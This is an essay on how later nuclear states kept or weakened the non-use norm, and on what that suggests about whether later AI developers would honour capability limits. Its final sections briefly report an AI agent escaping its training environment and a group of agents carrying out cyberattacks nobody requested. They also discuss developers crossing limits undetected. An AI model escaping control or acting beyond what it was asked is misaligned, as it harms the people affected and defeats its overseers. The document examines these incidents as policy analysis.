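The United States imposed economic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests. Tannenwald thinks these helped persuade Indian leaders that they had to show restraint, and the two countries agreed in 1999 to respect a moratorium on tests. But the pressure soon faded because the United States wanted Pakistan's support for its wars and India's help in balancing China. Neither country had to accept legal limits on its arsenal or even sign the treaty banning nuclear tests.

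The largest reward was the 2008 agreement on civil nuclear trade between the United States and India. India could now buy nuclear fuel and reactors from abroad while keeping its weapons and staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India had used its no-first-use pledge to help win the agreement, so in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms the agreement looks like an established power rewarding a newcomer for good conduct.

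Pakistan had not used a nuclear weapon either, but it got no nuclear trade agreement with the United States like India's. It had refused to promise no first use, and one of its leading nuclear scientists, A. Q. Khan, had sold weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It was also of no use to the United States against China. Because of these differences, nobody can say how much India's no-first-use pledge mattered by itself. India's restraint was probably necessary for the deal but not the main reason for it, since an American government would have struggled to defend nuclear trade with a country that kept threatening its neighbour.

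If India kept the norm only to get the deal, its commitment should have weakened after 2008. There is some evidence that it did, since two defence ministers expressed doubts and Modi boasted about the bomb after that date. But the no-first-use pledge has survived for 18 years. In April 2014, as he was leaving office, Singh called on all nuclear-armed states to establish a global norm of no first use. He had won the deal years earlier and had little to gain by saying this. India could still lose nuclear trade by using a weapon first, so the deal still gives it a reason for restraint, even if its leaders feel less need to prove themselves.

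The deal seems to have had a worse effect on Pakistan. Tannenwald writes that it irritated Pakistan, which has since steadily expanded its arsenal. Pakistan was also responding to India's army and its plans for a quick invasion, so the deal explains only part of the growth. Still, Pakistani leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington rewarded states more for being useful to it than for showing nuclear restraint.

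In an essay in *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, a volume by Tannenwald and Acton, Tannenwald calls this unequal treatment "normative inconsistency" and gives the example of India and Israel being treated differently from Iran and North Korea. When outsiders enforce a norm this way, governments learn to seek powerful friends. North Korea may hope that the United States will one day accept its weapons as it accepted India's.

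### What the law requires

No treaty or court ruling flatly forbids India, Pakistan or North Korea to use a nuclear weapon. The NPT would require India or Pakistan to give up its weapons if either joined, but it contains no explicit ban on using them, so neither country has escaped such a ban by staying out. The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

The most important legal statement is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly. The judges found unanimously that international law contains no specific permission to use nuclear weapons, and found by eleven votes to three that it contains no comprehensive ban. They agreed unanimously that any use would have to meet the UN Charter's rules on self-defence and comply with humanitarian law, which forbids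 attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

The court split seven to seven on the central question, and its president cast the deciding vote. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The tie makes the judges look more permissive than they were, because three of the seven who voted against this conclusion evidently wanted a stricter answer. They had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists.

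An advisory opinion is not binding, but the rules of self-defence and humanitarian law bind India, Pakistan and North Korea whether or not they belong to the NPT. Pakistan can try to fit its policy into the gap the court left for threats to a state's survival, since Kidwai said in 2002 that it would use nuclear weapons only if its "very existence" were in danger. It would have a much weaker case for using them against a few Indian brigades that had seized a strip of farmland. North Korea's law lets it use a nuclear weapon merely to gain the initiative in a war, which is even harder to defend as a matter of survival.

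The International Court of Justice considered whether 50 years of non-use had created a rule of customary law, which can bind states that have not signed a treaty. A practice becomes custom only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. The court could not conclude that such a belief existed because governments were too deeply divided on the question. Political scientists who study the record of non-use also have difficulty establishing whether states refrained out of a sense of obligation.

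The court did find unanimously that there is a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, later sued India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom for neglecting that duty. The Wire reported that in the case against India, the Marshall Islands argued that a country could not escape the duty by staying outside the NPT. The court dismissed all three cases in 2016 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on that argument.

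Security Council Resolution 1172, passed unanimously in June 1998, is mainly about testing and building weapons. The resolution (United Nations, 1998) condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests and demanded that there be no more. In weaker language, it called on both countries to stop developing and deploying nuclear weapons and urged them to join the NPT. It also declared that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state.

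The resolution urges both countries to avoid provocations and threatening military movements, but it contains no rule about using nuclear weapons. It imposes no sanctions and does not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the usual basis for measures the council intends to enforce. India and Pakistan have not tested since, but they ignored the call to stop building weapons. All five permanent members of the council had nuclear weapons. During the debate, Gambia's representative objected that it was unjustifiable to have one set of rules for some states and another for the rest.

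The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans their use, but only for states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has. The Wire reported that when the treaty took effect in 2021, India said it was not bound by it and that the treaty neither created customary law nor set new norms. The Pakistani foreign ministry's *Press Statement on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* takes almost the same position. Both governments were trying to prevent a treaty they had rejected from binding them later as custom. Their careful objections suggest they think international law has some influence on them.

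According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, a state that joined the treaty while it still had nuclear weapons would have to take them out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, present a plan for destroying them. A government willing to promise no first use but unwilling to disarm therefore has no treaty to sign, although India has proposed a no-first-use treaty since the 1980s.

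### What India and Pakistan learned from their crises

Tannenwald finds that crises between India and Pakistan have not led even to talks on stabilizing deterrence, let alone agreements like those that followed the Cuban missile crisis. She cites a 2020 study in which Sameer Lalwani and others argue that the lack of foreign objections to actions such as the Balakot strike has "cumulatively emboldened" Indian leaders.

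Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that repeated behaviour can become habit, and India and Pakistan have some useful habits, such as exchanging lists of their nuclear sites every year. In 2002, Musharraf also accepted Powell's reminder of the record of nuclear non-use. But the strongest lessons both governments drew from the crises of 2019 and 2025 were about how hard to strike with conventional weapons. Not using nuclear weapons may have become a habit that they have not thought much about, and such a habit might not last if one of them began to lose a major war.

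### How little a clean record proves

India and Pakistan have been through six military crises since their 1998 nuclear tests (in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025), and neither used a nuclear weapon in any of them. Six crises are too few to offer much reassurance. If each crisis carries the same risk *p* of nuclear use, and the outcome of one does not affect the next, the chance of getting through all six without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)⁶.

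| Risk of nuclear use in each crisis | Chance of six crises without it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 39% | 5% |

Statisticians often treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. By that standard, the six crises rule out only risks above 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 percent per crisis. The actual risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot exclude one that high. Even a 5 percent risk per crisis, which would be alarming, would produce six crises without nuclear use about three times in four. It would take 59 crises between India and Pakistan without nuclear use to rule out a risk above 5 percent, and 299 to rule out one above 1 percent.

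Someone who began by treating every level of risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would now put the chance of nuclear use in the next crisis at 12.5 percent. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, and would be much lower for someone who began by thinking that leaders almost never choose nuclear war.

The two assumptions behind the table are also doubtful. The crises surely did not carry equal risk, since India did not attack at all in 2008 but bombed air bases in 2025. If the risks were unequal but independent, 39 percent would still be the upper limit for their average, but the average can be low even if one crisis was very dangerous. If five crises had carried no risk and the sixth a risk of 50 percent, the average would be only about 8 percent, but the chance of a clean record would have been 50 percent.

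Earlier crises also influenced later ones. Leaders may have learned caution from the early ones, which would make the next crisis safer than the record implies, but they may also have learned that they could go further each time, which would make it more dangerous. The statements and military plans that followed 2025 suggest that they learned to go further, though that year's losses may have made them somewhat more cautious.

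Adding the crises of the Cold War would lengthen the record and reduce the upper limit on the risk. But this would assume that India and Pakistan face the same risk as the United States and the Soviet Union did, which is in dispute. North Korea's record is weaker still. If 2013 and 2017 count as its nuclear crises, two crises without nuclear use are compatible with a risk of up to 78 percent in each. Even a long record would show that the risk was low without showing why.

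### The early powers dispute the norm too

Judging the later nuclear states by this norm makes sense only if the early ones follow it. Malley and colleagues point out that research on the taboo is almost entirely about Western states during the Cold War. They expected India to treat nuclear weapons much as Western countries have, as tools for coercion rather than for fighting wars.

Goddard and Larkin argue in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that people constantly dispute what the norm means, though scholars have treated it as a fixed rule. Leaders have several moral commitments and can use one to justify not following another. During the Cold War, American leaders felt a duty to defend their country, which conflicted with the prohibition on nuclear use. The outcome of such a conflict depends partly on who wins the argument, so a norm can change even while everyone claims to respect it.

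The current argument in the United States is about small, accurate nuclear weapons. The Minuteman III missile has a yield of 300 kilotons and typically lands 120 to 200 metres from its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set to a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite a calculation that an attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. The lower figure assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which limits fallout, and that the attack goes entirely as planned.

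A nuclear weapon accurate enough to kill very few civilians might be acceptable if nuclear weapons are wrong because they kill civilians, but not if they are wrong in themselves. Goddard and Larkin warn that disarmament campaigners who condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate may unintentionally help supporters of newer, more accurate weapons, who can reply that these are not indiscriminate. Sannia Abdullah's claim that limited nuclear use could be ethical for Pakistan therefore closely resembles an argument made in Washington.

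Russia has challenged the norm more openly. Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine. Goddard and Larkin quote his warning that Russia would use the weapons to protect "the existence of the Russian state, our sovereignty and independence". Pakistan also says it would use them to save the state. But Russia was the invader, and its threats helped to shield its conventional war from outside interference. This is closer to what India accuses Pakistan of doing with its arsenal in Kashmir.

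Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, so it has kept the tradition while weakening the taboo against making threats. The Tannenwald and Acton volume shows that this weakening began earlier. Russian leaders talked of putting nuclear forces on alert during the 2014 operation in Crimea, and President Trump threatened to "totally destroy" North Korea in 2017. Tannenwald feared that such threats by a leading democracy would set a particularly damaging example.

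Later nuclear states have copied the earlier ones. India took its exception for chemical and biological attacks from American policy, Pakistan borrowed from NATO's plans for defending Europe, and the conditions in North Korea's 2022 law resemble Russia's. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread from states that others see as successful, but doctrines evidently spread the same way. A government that studies the established powers can learn how to threaten first use as well as how to talk about responsibility.

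Russia's threats since 2022 have not clearly changed how India, Pakistan or North Korea behave. North Korea passed its nuclear law seven months after the invasion of Ukraine, but it had claimed a right to pre-emptive attack years before. India and Pakistan used less nuclear rhetoric in their 2025 crisis than in several earlier ones, even after three years of Russian threats. The greater danger may be that if Russia faces few consequences for its threats, other governments will expect fewer for their own.

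Paul Kapur concludes that India will respect the taboo about as well as the traditional nuclear states did, and that it would do no worse than the Cold War superpowers even if it dropped its no-first-use pledge. In her Stimson Center essay, Tannenwald accepts the comparison but rejects it as a defence of dropping the pledge. She argues that norms build on what came before, so a country that abandons a pledge weakens the norm even if others never made one. Both can be right, since Kapur compares India with other countries and Tannenwald with its own past.

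Early nuclear states as well as latecomers observe the norm weakly. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only China, an early one, and India, a latecomer, have an official policy of no first use. A state's conventional strength often predicts its policy better than the date of its first test. Cold War NATO, Pakistan and North Korea all reserved first use against opponents with stronger conventional forces, and Russia dropped the Soviet pledge when its own conventional forces declined. China and the United States are exceptions. China made its pledge in 1964, when it was far weaker than either superpower, and the United States has never made one, even with the strongest conventional forces in the world.

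## What the nuclear record suggests about AI limits and later developers

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, called for limits on how fast or how far their industry advances. If the leading companies agreed on limits, other developers who had no part in making them would soon reach the same capability, much as Pakistan and North Korea acquired the bomb after having no part in making the nuclear taboo. The nuclear record suggests that latecomers keep a limit when they give up little by doing so or get something they want in return. There are almost no examples in that record of a latecomer keeping a limit that required a large sacrifice, and a limit on AI could cost a company sales every month.

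### Developers a few months behind

The strongest AI models available in December 2026 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind. Many of their models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot recall them after release. Chinese companies have less capital than their American rivals, and US export controls deny them the most advanced chips. According to Brookings, they have compensated with more efficient algorithms and engineering.

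They have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but said these companies had broken the American developers' terms of use and made distillation the core of their strategy. In February, The Decoder reported, Anthropic had accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

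The accusers have an interest in attributing China's progress to copying. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents also found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American AI models in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Nuclear latecomers sometimes relied on the early powers' exports too. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

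Distillation makes it easier to catch up with the leaders than to overtake them. If American companies stopped at a limit, Chinese companies that rely on distillation would have nothing stronger to copy and might slow down. Chinese companies that can advance on their own would have to decide whether to stop.

### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2026 that exporting advanced chips to China would be like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest (2026). His comparison is about non-proliferation, or who should have the technology. It gives no reason to expect that a country that already had advanced AI would use it with restraint.

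In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued by analogy with nuclear deterrence that states could keep one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They also wanted governments to guard AI chips much as they guard the material for nuclear bombs. A latecomer would then hold back out of fear, without needing to believe in any norm.

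In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected non-proliferation as a model for it. They argued that the knowledge needed to build AI is too widespread for governments to contain, and that keeping AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. China's progress despite export controls on chips supports their claim about containment. Their prediction that AI would take decades to transform society looks weaker now that AI is helping to build its successors.

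The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons on political grounds. It criticises the American view of AI as a contest in which the first country to build human-level AI wins a decisive strategic advantage. A government that takes this view will struggle to persuade its rival that a proposed limit is for everyone's safety.

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies slow down and that democracies coordinate their rules, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan in those terms. India complained for decades that the NPT preserved other countries' advantage,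 and China could say the same of an AI limit that came with chip controls.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants both coordination and export controls because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union followed their own hotline with much wider arms control, but India and Pakistan have not done the same with theirs.

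### What happened to the Seoul promises

AI companies have already made one set of promises that included some latecomers. According to Open Philanthropy, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework explaining at what level it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

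Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, signed in Seoul, and MiniMax signed later. Neither had published a framework by the deadline, but two other companies from outside the leading group, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and StepFun did not sign, although DeepSeek and other Chinese companies made similar promises at home in December 2024.

Latecomers were therefore willing to sign the commitments but less reliable about keeping them. This is limited evidence about a stricter agreement, because the commitments let each company set its own thresholds and carried no penalty. Whether a company publishes a document, and how good that document is, also does not establish whether the company would stop short of a dangerous model.

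The next prominent agreement did not include the Chinese companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all American.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

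On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

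One proposal was to measure AI progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores the week before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he accepted that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

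Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's equivalent figures. This is a small sign that a norm is spreading, at least between two leaders who already wanted one. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) argues that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Limiting it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The same gap would help a latecomer that used distillation after pretraining, because its model could gain skills from an American one without changing its pretraining score.

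A latecomer would at first have a good reason to support these limits. If the leaders stopped for a year, a rival six months behind would spend the first six months catching up and give up nothing. The limit would then begin to apply to it, and it would lose interest in the agreement because it could take the lead by going past the limit.

Altman and Brockman's condition for passing a limit could make this worse. Companies with large safety teams would more easily show that their safeguards were adequate, so the leaders might move past the limit while a latecomer had to wait. The latecomer could then see the safety rule as a way to keep it behind. The leaders could reduce this problem by sharing their safety methods, although some of these might also help a competitor build better models.

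A latecomer might have a stronger reason to comply if it fears its own model. A nuclear strike does its immediate damage to the enemy, whereas an AI system that escapes control could harm its developer first. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. A Chinese developer that believed its next model might also escape would have reason to stop even if nobody was monitoring it, but a company that is behind has a motive to doubt the danger.

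### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to make the agreement. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

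China, India and Brazil belong to the G20, so the home countries of later developers would help write these rules. This is an advantage over the White House accord and the NPT, which India refused to join partly because it gave five countries special status. A government that has negotiated a rule also finds it harder to dismiss it as someone else's. At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

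Status is the main thing the compact could offer a latecomer. A Chinese company that accepted outside checks might win foreign customers more easily, much as India used its record of nuclear restraint to gain civil nuclear trade. Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This would help a country with few specialists of its own but would matter less to China.

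The guardrails would also be fairly easy to accept, since none of them limits capability. This makes signatures more likely but less meaningful, because a developer could report its incidents, admit inspectors and still build the most powerful model it could.

American opposition may be the larger obstacle. Hours before Burnham spoke at the United Nations, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to restrain "super intelligence". Later nuclear states borrowed their exceptions and first-use doctrines from earlier ones, and China would have little reason to accept limits that the United States had refused. The size of the danger is also in dispute. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI is already helping to build new models, but that how far this will go is "highly uncertain".

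### Hidden breaches and steady gains

The world would know within hours if a state used a nuclear weapon, but a company could train a model beyond an agreed limit without anyone except its own staff knowing. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies.

This matters because a developer with no moral objection would compare its gain with the risk of getting caught. To use invented figures, if crossing a limit brought the developer a gain of 10 and discovery brought a loss of 50, it would comply only if the chance of discovery was above 20 percent. If the gain rose to 40, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. A software company might cross a limit without being discovered, whereas a state that used a nuclear weapon would be certain to be found out.

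Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Beijing would probably be reluctant to give American evaluators such access to Chinese companies. Discovery alone also may not be enough to stop a developer. Inspectors found signs in the early 1990s that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, but the country still built a bomb.

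The larger difference is in how much restraint requires a country or developer to give up. In an ordinary year a nuclear state loses nothing by leaving its weapons unused, and even at Kargil neither India nor Pakistan had much use for them. An AI developer that stopped at a limit would give up better products and scientific results from the first day. Its government might lose military advantages too, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing security interest in the most capable systems. The long nuclear record therefore provides little evidence about whether latecomers would keep a rule that made them give something up all the time.

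AI has also had no disaster like Hiroshima, which showed the world the horrendous effects that Paul thinks help to restrain nuclear states. Amodei's main example of AI danger is a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He accepts that people can easily dismiss it because it hurt no one and did little economic damage.

### Closer to non-proliferation than to non-use

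The nuclear taboo restricts what states do with weapons they already have, whereas a limit on AI capabilities would restrict what developers may build. Most current proposals for AI therefore resemble nuclear non-proliferation or the ban on nuclear tests. Anthropic has also urged the United States to tighten controls on chips and disrupt distillation, which would keep the technology from later developers without needing their consent.

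| Rule | What it restricts | How visible a breach is | What later entrants have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-use | Using a weapon in war | Unmistakable | All four later nuclear states have kept it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Acquiring a weapon | Can stay hidden for years | Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal |
| Moratorium on nuclear tests | Developing weapons by exploding them | Instruments detect all but very small tests | India and Pakistan have kept it since 1998, while North Korea has tested six times |
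| Proposed AI capability limits | Building a more capable model | Hard to see from outside the company | Developers have not yet agreed on any |

The later nuclear states in the table kept the rule against using nuclear weapons but rejected the rule against possessing them, which is discouraging for AI limits. But the table understates the success of non-proliferation because it includes only countries that built the bomb. Most countries joined the NPT and never built one. In return, they got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. An AI agreement might similarly offer later developers chips or access to the leaders' models in exchange for inspections, although present American policy is roughly the opposite.

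The moratorium on nuclear testing is a more hopeful precedent because it limits development, and India and Pakistan have kept it. But both had tested several devices before they stopped, and a new test would be easy to detect. Latecomers in AI might likewise accept a limit once they had caught up, which would be too late if the limit was meant to prevent models that capable.

Some of the proposals are closer to non-use. Burnham wants people to keep control over AI that helps build its successors, and Amodei has proposed speed limits to prevent AI from taking over that work completely. Such rules would let a latecomer keep its models but forbid one dangerous use of them. They should be easier for a Chinese company to accept than a ceiling set at the Americans' level, but harder for outsiders to check, because the forbidden work would happen on the company's own computers.
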